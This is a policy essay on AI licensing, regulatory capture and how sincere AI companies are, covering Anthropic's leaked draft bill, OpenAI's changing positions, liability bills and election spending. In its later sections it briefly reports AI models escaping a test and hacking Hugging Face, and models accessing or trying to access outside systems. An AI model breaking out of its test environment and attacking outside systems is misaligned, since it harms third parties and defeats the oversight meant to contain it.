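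Cimino replied that the thresholds came from California law. But that law, SB 53, uses them to define the catastrophic risks that developers must assess and plan for, while the draft lets the government intervene only when a risk meets the thresholds and is imminent. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model will help someone kill 1,000 people within a year. The expected toll is 100 deaths, twice the threshold, but a judge could reasonably decide that the danger was not imminent.

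The Commerce Department would have to prove its case to the court. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judges would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judges would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not also require them to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

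Cimino compared the procedure to emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that workplace-safety officials can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He wants the government to be able to take a model down immediately and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI could be permanent.

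Amodei defends the role of the court on other grounds. He argues that an agency with arbitrary power to block models never has to develop a rigorous procedure, so it may approve more models than an agency that must justify itself to a judge. The FDA's history is some evidence against this. After 1962 it could withhold approval of a new drug without first going to court, and it became slower and more demanding. But the FDA had to apply a legal standard, so its power was not arbitrary.

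Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify their own qualifications. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price.

A ban on paying for good results would not remove that pressure, because a dissatisfied developer could hire another evaluator next time. If an evaluator earned $2 million per assessment and did two a year for a developer, keeping that client for five years would bring in $20 million. Credit-rating agencies, which R Street Institute offers as an example of private oversight, had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the mortgage securities the banks were selling.

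The draft would preempt state rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation, but not laws on matters such as child safety. According to Hashim, the draft, unlike the FRONTIER Act, would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it even harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could strengthen the federal rules. Hashim still preferred the draft to the FRONTIER Act on some points, including companies' security and the risks of automated AI research.

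### How did Anthropic respond?

A company spokesperson first said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After the backlash, Cimino conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough". He promised to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models, and agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds. But he defended limited preemption as common in federal law, and noted that some members of Congress would be reluctant to pass a bill without it.

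In December, Amodei took responsibility for the mistakes. He wrote that congressional offices had asked for a draft, and that Anthropic should not have made it look like a complete bill. He had not read it himself, because it was not a major effort to pass a law. He also insisted that Anthropic had always advocated the same things in private as in its published proposals.

The draft is hard to reconcile with that last claim. Anthropic's June framework would let the government stop a developer from releasing more models if the developer had skipped an evaluation or used an unqualified evaluator. The draft allowed blocking only in cases of imminent catastrophe and let evaluators vouch for themselves. Anthropic can fairly reply that the framework listed ways of blocking models only as options, and that going to court was one of them. But when Cimino promised to bring the preemption clause closer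 to the framework, he was admitting that the two differed.

### Entry barriers, weak rules or ordinary compromise?

A company that wanted to keep competitors out would write a different bill from one that wanted to be left alone.

| Feature | To create entry barriers | To keep regulation weak | Leaked draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small developers | Cover them | Exempt them or make their duties light | Uses a $500 million revenue test |
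| Outside evaluation | Make it demanding and expensive | Make it cheap and easy to pass | Lets evaluators certify themselves |
| Blocking a model | Make it easy, especially for newcomers' models | Make it difficult | Requires proof of an imminent catastrophe in court |
| State laws | Keep those that burden rivals most | Replace them | Replaces several kinds of safety rule |
| Future standards | Let a friendly regulator raise them | Make them hard to raise | Leaves changes to Congress |

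The draft looks much more like an attempt to keep regulation weak than like regulatory capture. Its computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, so it would cover some developers that SB 53 does not. But a cheap evaluation would hardly stop a serious competitor.

Fear of official discretion is another possible explanation. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about the government's ability to enforce them against everyone. The Commerce Department had forced Fable offline four months earlier. Stanciuc reports that the draft would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model, which a company with that worry would want. But Cimino said the draft would not replace export controls, which the department had used against Fable. If he is right, the draft might not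 have prevented another such order.

Ordinary compromise explains the preemption clause fairly well. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had included a three-year preemption of state laws in their own draft in June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Compromise is a weaker explanation for letting evaluators certify themselves, because it is hard to see whose vote that would have won. Mowshowitz also thinks a bill that a company circulates shows what the company is asking for, so he inferred from Anthropic's draft that it would accept weak rules.

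The draft did not capture anything under Carpenter's criteria, because it did not become law. The original FRONTIER Act would also have preempted state laws on frontier AI. But Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in December that the revised version and the two other main frontier bills would leave stronger state laws in force, and that all three would let the government block dangerous models. The draft may have been an attempt at corrosive capture, but Anthropic's intent is uncertain, because the company had published a stronger framework and was willing to change the draft once critics objected.

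Anthropic has since asked for more. Amodei published five principles for AI legislation on November 30, as Democrats prepared to take control of both houses of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A week later, he wrote that federal rules should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed.

If the draft was a mistake, as Amodei says, we would expect this correction. But a company that wanted weak rules would also have had reason to change course, because the new Congress was less likely to pass them. Amodei has promised to judge state and federal bills by how well they match his principles. If Anthropic endorses a bill that would make its models easier to block and would leave stronger state laws in place, that will be better evidence of its motives than another essay.

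### A charge that fits every outcome

If a critic treats a company's support for any AI rule as capture and its opposition to any AI rule as greed, no decision by the company can count against the critic's view. Anthropic supported SB 53, so the critic can say it was trying to burden competitors. If Anthropic had opposed the law, the critic would have said it was avoiding costs.

Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking too much regulation and Hashim accused it of seeking too little, but neither made this mistake, because they are different people with different benchmarks. Sacks thinks a new AI agency would harm the public by slowing American developers, while Hashim thinks weak rules would leave the public exposed to dangerous models. Much of their disagreement is about which rules are good, which knowing Anthropic's motives wouldn't resolve.

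To be testable, an accusation of regulatory capture must name a rule and predict how the company will respond to its details. If Anthropic wants to keep out start-ups, it should oppose revenue thresholds or try to lower them. It has instead supported thresholds that exempt most start-ups, which counts against the accusation. If it wants to eliminate open-weight competitors, it should resist provisions that make safety rules workable for them, but its general statements so far don't show whether it would. If it wants a weak national law, it should reject federal bills that leave strong state laws in place. Amodei has now said Anthropic will support such bills, and its conduct in 2027 can show whether he meant it.

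### Good rules that enrich their supporters

A rule can be worth having even if a company supports it for profit. Kahn gives the example of restaurants. Large chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, and they have more political influence. But San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite these rules, and diners are better off with them.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI licence prevents $10 billion of expected harm a year but makes customers pay $1 billion more, half of which becomes extra profit for the leading companies. Customers and the rest of the public are still $9 billion better off.

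The profit does give lawmakers a reason to look for a better version of the rule. Suppose that exempting small developers would reduce the safety benefit by $200 million but cut the cost to customers from $1 billion to $300 million. The public would be $9.5 billion a year better off than with no licence, compared with $9 billion without the exemption. If a leading company persuaded lawmakers to reject the exemption, its lobbying would cost the public $500 million a year, and that would be capture even though the licence did more good than harm.

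Critics are most useful when they propose an alternative. Sacks's objection to "a DMV for AI" applies to almost any agency, so it gives lawmakers little help in designing one that protects incumbents less. Safety advocates objected to particular clauses in Anthropic's draft, and their complaints suggest specific amendments, such as setting official standards for evaluators and requiring judges to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model in use.

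## What does opposition to licensing reveal about a company's sincerity?

Lawmakers can judge a rule without knowing why a company opposes it. But they often depend on AI companies for facts they can't check, such as how well the safety tests work or how much harm a month's delay would do. A company is an unreliable source for those facts if its answers depend on what is profitable for it.

A company is sincere about a position if it would hold that position, for the reason it gives, even if its profits were unaffected. Meta says that reviewing models before release would make the United States lose its lead. Meta is sincere about this if it would still say it while earning the same with or without a review.

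Sincerity is different from being right. A company can honestly believe that safety tests are useless and be mistaken. An insincere company can also repeat a good argument that its lobbyists found, so exposing a company's motives doesn't refute what it says.

An insincere company need not be lying either. Its executives may come to believe an argument because it suits their employer, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. The company would still be insincere under the definition, because the executives would not have kept the belief if it weren't profitable. Motivated reasoning is also harder to detect than a lie, since the executives' private emails will match their public statements.

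People within a company may also disagree. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the main donors to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Transformer reported that when the network's advocacy arm endorsed Illinois's AI audit law after it had passed, an OpenAI researcher called this "a possible sign of improvement" in the group's behaviour. The researcher evidently disapproved of the group's earlier behaviour, which Brockman had helped fund. A company's official position reflects the views of those who won the internal argument, and employees who argued for a different position may have been sincere.

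### How much is opposition worth as evidence?

The strength of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose, with invented numbers, there are 100 sincere companies and 100 that care only about profit, and 60 of the sincere ones would oppose a particular licence.

Suppose 100 companies are sincere, 100 are driven by profit, and 60 of the sincere ones oppose a licence. If the licence would raise profits, perhaps only 20 of the profit-driven companies would oppose it. Sincere companies would then make up 60 of the 80 opponents, so a company's opposition would raise the chance that it is sincere from 50 to 75 percent. If the licence would lower profits, perhaps 80 of the profit-driven companies would oppose it. Sincere companies would then make up only 60 of the 140 opponents, so opposition would lower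 the chance from 50 to 43 percent.

| Would the licence raise profits? | Profit-driven companies that oppose it | Chance that an opponent is sincere | Chance that a supporter is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20% | 75% | 33% |
| No | 80% | 43% | 67% |

An observer who doesn't know whether the licence would pay has to average the two cases. If q is the probability that it would pay, the share of profit-driven companies that oppose it is

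0.2q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8 − 0.6q

This share equals the sincere companies' 60 percent when q is one third, so opposition is evidence that a company is sincere only if the licence had more than a one in three chance of raising its profits. Even at q = ½, opposition raises the chance that the company is sincere only to about 55 percent.

By the net-gain formula, a licence that exempts start-ups and can't be enforced against free foreign models would probably cost a leading developer more than it brought in. Opposing such a licence is therefore weak evidence that a company cares mainly about profit, and supporting it is somewhat stronger evidence of sincerity. When OpenAI asked for a licensing agency in 2023, it was ahead of its competitors and nobody had set a threshold for exemption. A licence could well have been profitable for the company, so the request did little to show that OpenAI was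 sincere.

The result also depends on the assumption that 60 percent of sincere companies would oppose the licence. If the honest objections were strong enough that 90 percent would oppose it, opposition would slightly raise the probability that a company is sincere, to 53 percent, even when the licence was unprofitable.

### Objections that a sincere company could hold

People with no AI revenue to protect also oppose licensing. The former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission who wrote the Brookings essay oversaw more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum. Broadcasters originally had to serve goals such as fairness and a diversity of voices in return for their licences. Over time the industry got those duties weakened or removed, and the licences came to protect the businesses that held them. Google, Meta and Microsoft give money to Brookings, but the essay proposes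 a new federal agency with the power to enforce standards on every AI provider, large or small, which is not what those companies want.

That proposal suggests how to examine a company's objections. A company that opposes a licence for a good reason should be willing to accept another rule that avoids the problem and still controls the danger.

**The tests are immature.** A licence that depends on a test is only as reliable as that test. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that evaluators have no agreed methods for measuring whether a model could escape human control, or even whether it could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Suppose two in every 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones but also fails 10 percent of the safe ones. Officials would refuse about 11 of every 100 models, and fewer than two of those would be dangerous.

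A company that sincerely opposes licensing because tests are too inaccurate would accept compulsory tests with published results, and would specify how accurate the tests must become before a failure could block a release. OpenAI has offered the tests and publication but has not specified the accuracy required. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with his message, that in June 2026 Altman urged members of Congress to reject approval before release and to give the Commerce Department more money and scientists for testing. This arrangement also suits OpenAI's profits, because the public pays for better tests and no result can stop a sale. If nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, releasing it could be a mistake, just as blocking it could be.

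**Officials lack expertise.** Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. An agency without such people might approve what it can't understand, or refuse everything unfamiliar, as one FDA reviewer apparently did with heart drugs. An insincere company would complain about incompetent officials but oppose paying for competent ones. OpenAI passes this test, because its June 2026 blueprint would give the federal testing body CAISI special hiring powers and secure computers, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Meta's offer to lend the government technical staff also helps, although borrowed staff may be reluctant to criticise their employer. The companies would also benefit from a capable agency, since it would finish its reviews sooner.

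Review delays safety fixes as well as products. If every update needed approval, a developer that found a flaw would have to leave the flawed version in use while officials examined the repair. Delay can also hurt people who defend computer systems. Lehane cites Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", a limited period when the best models can help secure critical systems before attackers have equally powerful ones. Lawmakers could let developers release repairs immediately and give defenders early access, while ordinary customers, who bring in most of the revenue, would still have to wait. This objection is the one most closely aligned with profit. If a company still opposed the licence with these exemptions, its concern would probably be the delay to sales.

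One objection to licensing is that rules go out of date. The Brookings author thinks it is hard to write standards for a technology when nobody knows what is coming. He would regulate effects instead of designs, as the Federal Communications Commission did when it tested the toy Tickle Me Elmo for radio interference without telling its maker how to build it. Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy also supports the objection, because trivial items took up most of the compliance work. But the objection applies more to detailed statutes than to licences, because an agency that judges each model separately can change its methods without asking Congress. A company that fears outdated rules should want an agency to be able to revise them. Anthropic's leaked draft bill left revisions to Congress, which would have made outdated rules more likely and spared Anthropic from new demands.

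**The rules don't bind foreign developers.** If Chinese companies can release equally dangerous models, American licensing may reduce the country's sales and influence without making anyone much safer. A company that sincerely holds this objection would accept rules for every model sold in the United States, as Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed, or an international agreement. Lehane says OpenAI will push for compatible international rules on when to slow or stop development, "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". Such an agreement could be expensive for OpenAI. But a company that will accept limits only after China does may never have to accept any, so it risks little by setting that condition. OpenAI has at least asked for national rules in the meantime.

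All five objections are reasonable, and each would save the companies money if lawmakers accepted it. A company's choice of objection is therefore poor evidence of whether it is sincere. Its behaviour is better evidence, especially when the political climate changes, when someone proposes an alternative to licensing, when it lobbies in private, or when honesty would cost it money.

### Why did OpenAI change its position?

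A sincere position should survive a change of government unless the reasons for it have changed too. Altman suggested a licensing agency to the Senate in 2023, when senators were worried about AI. By 2025 they were worried about China, and he told them that required vetting would be disastrous. His change of position has at least five possible explanations.

One explanation is that Altman never meant his call for licensing. The scientist Gary Marcus testified beside him in 2023 and believed him. In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, Marcus (2025) writes that he probably shouldn't have, because Altman is very good at telling people what they want to hear. His best evidence is that OpenAI was lobbying the European Union to weaken its AI Act while Altman was asking Congress for regulation. At one point, Altman threatened to withdraw from the EU. This is awkward for OpenAI, but the AI Act was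 a different kind of rule, and a company could want licences for much more powerful future models while thinking Europe was regulating the current ones badly.

Another explanation is that OpenAI adapted to a new president. In March 2025, Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) observed that the top AI companies had stopped begging for regulation and now talked about growth and beating China. The cover of OpenAI's submission to the White House that month (Lehane, 2025) quoted President Trump's order on America's "global dominance". Microsoft's tone changed at about the same time, which suggests that both companies were responding to the same thing.

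The leading companies also faced the same competitors. DeepSeek's progress had made delay more harmful to all of them, so a profit-driven OpenAI would have turned against licensing in 2025 under any president.

Altman may instead have sincerely changed his mind. By 2025, OpenAI had released several more powerful models without a catastrophe, and he might have concluded that official approval was unnecessary. He might also have trusted a licensing agency less under the new administration. If so, we would expect him to say what had persuaded him. Lehane did this in September 2026, when he said a recent jump in capabilities had led OpenAI to support some bills it had not previously endorsed. Marcus reports no similar explanation for Altman's change in 2025.

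OpenAI had changed its position on licensing by June 2026 at the latest, when it clearly rejected licensing in its blueprint. Altman's earlier remark about vetting was ambiguous and may not have been a rejection.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 helps separate these explanations, because the company moved back towards regulation while Trump was still president. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53 after its own models had escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This weakens the idea that OpenAI simply says whatever the president likes, although the political mood had changed too. The White House had begun reviewing models, and OpenAI's hopes for a friendly federal law were fading. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* describes Lehane's campaign for state laws as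 a backup plan.

Growing concern about dangerous models could explain why OpenAI now wants audits and incident reports. It doesn't explain why OpenAI still opposes requiring official approval, which Altman suggested when models were much weaker. Immature tests can't explain it either, because the tests were even less mature in 2023. Higher costs of delay are consistent with both the change in 2025 and the continued refusal in 2026, and so is distrust of the officials who would grant the licences. Dean Ball shared that distrust. Mowshowitz quotes him praising OpenAI's blueprint because it would keep the tests in a civilian agency and mostly unclassified, so that they would not turn into a licensing regime.

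OpenAI and its critics disagree about whether the company supported SB 53. Constantin says OpenAI opposed it, while Lehane lists it among the laws that OpenAI has supported. In August 2025, while California was considering the bill, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Governor Newsom warning against a "patchwork" of state rules and asking him to align California's with national and global standards. The letter is hard to describe as support for a new state law. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI accepted SB 53 after it passed.

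Other companies seem more consistent, but consistency is evidence of sincerity only if a company's interests or the politics have changed. Meta has opposed strict rules since 2023, and for much of that time its open-weight strategy gave it a reason to. Anthropic is a better test. In 2025, when Washington was hostile to AI regulation, it opposed a federal ban on enforcing state AI laws, and a White House adviser attacked it for doing so. Anthropic has been less consistent about the kind of rule it wants.

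### Who supports a substitute that costs something?

Supporting a substitute for licensing is good evidence of sincerity only if a purely profit-driven company would refuse to support it. Support for compulsory audits mostly fails this test. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which requires such audits, and the publication Transformer took the endorsements as a sign that neither company expected compliance to be a burden. A company with billions of dollars in revenue can easily afford to spend a few million on an audit to improve its reputation.

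OpenAI's September 2026 requests have the same weakness. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026), a well-resourced frontier developer already does everything on the list, while a smaller one would have to build a department to comply. Lehane partly answers this criticism by asking Congress to exempt start-ups and other small developers. The Next Web also reports that OpenAI asked for safety evaluations that a model must pass before deployment. These would come close to licensing if the government ran them, but Lehane's essay mentions such a check only as something OpenAI set up for its own model Astra.

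Liability is a more demanding substitute for licensing. It makes the developer pay for a disaster afterwards, whereas licensing has officials try to prevent one in advance. Liability doesn't require a pre-release test, an expert agency or a delay, so a company that opposes licensing because tests are immature, officials know too little or reviews are slow has good reason to accept liability.

A 2026 bill in Illinois showed how two companies felt about this. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on February 4, according to PPC Land. The bill would have protected frontier developers from liability when their models caused death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Fortune (2026). The protection would have applied even if a model had helped someone make or use a biological or nuclear weapon. One condition was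 that the developer had published reports on safety, security and transparency. The bill covered models trained with more than $100 million of computing power, which probably included those of OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to reporting quoted in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026).

OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. An Anthropic official told reporters that a good transparency law should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

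A company could have an honest reason to want limited liability, because a court might blame a careful developer for a terrorist's crime and one verdict could bankrupt it. But a company with that worry could ask for a cap on damages, or for protection that depends on meeting a strict safety standard. Publishing reports is a much weaker condition. OpenAI's support for the bill is therefore hard to reconcile with the usual objections to licensing, since the company was opposing both official control before a disaster and much of the financial responsibility after one.

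OpenAI seems to have retreated quickly. According to Mowshowitz's summary, its June 2 blueprint called for real accountability, including liability, with no blanket exemptions. The company might reply that SB 3444 was not a blanket exemption, because it came with conditions.

The Illinois bill would have protected Anthropic too, so by opposing it the company argued against its own financial interest. But opposing an unpopular bill that will probably fail lets a company look responsible without giving up much. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who also opposed the bill, thought it had only a slim chance of passing and said 90 percent of people polled in Illinois were against such exemptions. Anthropic's position is at least consistent with its 2024 letter on SB 1047, which also favoured holding developers responsible after a catastrophe.

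OpenAI's support is the more informative of the two positions. A company gains no popularity by defending a bill that nine in ten people dislike, so OpenAI probably wanted the protection.

But liability can't fully replace licensing. If a model caused $2 trillion in damage, no developer could pay for it, and a company that knows it can't lose more than it owns has too little reason to be careful. Someone who accepts liability but opposes licensing still has to explain how to prevent the largest disasters.

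### Do private lobbying and political money match the public position?

A company that says one thing to the public and another to legislators is probably being insincere with at least one of them. OpenAI was consistent on licensing in June 2026, when Altman reportedly gave members of Congress the same message in private as the company's published blueprint. It was less consistent in 2023, if Marcus is right about the EU. Anthropic's confidential draft bill of 2026 was weaker than the framework it had published.

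Agreement between a company's public and private statements rules out only some kinds of insincerity. The statements will also agree if the company openly argues for whatever is profitable, or if its executives have convinced themselves that the profitable position is right.

Political spending is further evidence, because donors put money behind their preferences. Two networks dominated AI-related spending in the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Its largest donors include Brockman and his wife, Anna, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Public First, which Anthropic helps to fund, wants stronger safeguards.

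The most recent totals come from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) and *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (Reuters, 2026).

| What the figure covers | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to affiliated political groups, as of late September | More than $180 million | Campaign Legal Center |
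| Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats, whole election cycle | $79 million | Stan |
| Spending by the two networks on primary elections | $50.7 million | Sledge |
| Leading the Future's money at its launch in August 2025 | About $100 million | Stan |
| Leading the Future's money after the election | Just over $20 million | Stan |
| Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action, in February and July 2026 | $40 million | Reuters |

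Total gifts are much larger than total spending partly because some of the money was still in the bank. Anthropic also barred the use of its money on elections, according to Sledge. That condition may matter less than it seems, because a group that pays its researchers and lobbyists with Anthropic's money can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

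Lehane lists the RAISE Act among the state laws that OpenAI has supported, so Brockman, OpenAI's president, was helping to fund a campaign against an author of a law that the company says it favours. The Next Web notes that the money was Brockman's and not OpenAI's, and that both positions make sense if the aim is to choose which state rules survive. But Brockman's spending was not entirely separate from the company. Transformer reports that Lehane told Wired he had advised Brockman on political spending "in a very general way". A legislator who saw OpenAI endorse a bill and Leading the Future then attack its author could reasonably discount the endorsement.

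Anthropic's donations are consistent with its public position, but they are weaker evidence of its sincerity than their size suggests. The $40 million it gave was less than six hours' revenue at its August 2026 rate. The donations would also make sense if Anthropic wanted rules that burdened its competitors.

Neither network campaigned mainly for or against licensing, and voters had other reasons to choose between candidates. The spending is therefore better evidence of donors' views on state laws and regulation in general than of their views on licensing AI models.

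The spending doesn't seem to have achieved much either. Leading the Future put $4.8 million behind Darline Graham, a Republican who lost the Senate race in South Carolina. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the group had received no new donations in the third quarter of the year. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Donors who stop giving after a string of defeats may have lost confidence in political spending without changing their minds about regulation.

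### Which positions went against a company's interest?

The best evidence of a company's sincerity is a position it expects to lose money by holding. Such positions are rare, and most have some hidden benefit.

The clearest evidence of OpenAI's sincerity is its request for a duty to warn organisations when a developer's models break through their security during testing. Lehane wants developers to give everyone affected prompt written notice. Reporting such accidents is embarrassing, and the rule would have applied to OpenAI's own attack on Hugging Face. But that attack was already public when OpenAI made the request, so the company had to show that it was doing something. The duty would also embarrass OpenAI's rivals, since models from Anthropic and Meta had accessed or tried to access outside systems too, according to The Next Web.

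Elon Musk seems to have had more to lose by supporting SB 1047 in 2024, since the bill could have slowed xAI's attempt to catch up. He had warned about AI for years before he founded the company, so his support was plausibly sincere. But he was also in a bitter dispute with OpenAI, which opposed the bill, and he may have enjoyed taking the other side.

Google and Meta have given less evidence of sincerity. Hassabis has suggested that safety tests could become compulsory, which might one day delay Google's models, but his suggestion places little burden on Google while the tests are voluntary. The audit that Meta accepted under the White House accord is also a small burden.

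Anthropic's request that the government be able to block the company's models is the strongest evidence of sincerity, because the risk to its sales probably outweighs any protection from competitors. Suppose half of sincere companies in Anthropic's position would make this request, compared with one in ten profit-driven ones. If Anthropic was equally likely to be sincere or profit-driven before the request, its chance of being sincere would rise to 83 percent.

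The estimate depends heavily on how much Anthropic gains from its reputation. The company sells mainly to businesses, which may prefer a cautious supplier, and it recruits researchers who worry about AI. If those advantages would lead three in ten profit-driven companies to make the same request, the chance that Anthropic is sincere falls to about 63 percent. It falls further if Anthropic expected Congress to ignore the request, because a company risks little by asking for a costly rule that it doesn't expect to pass.
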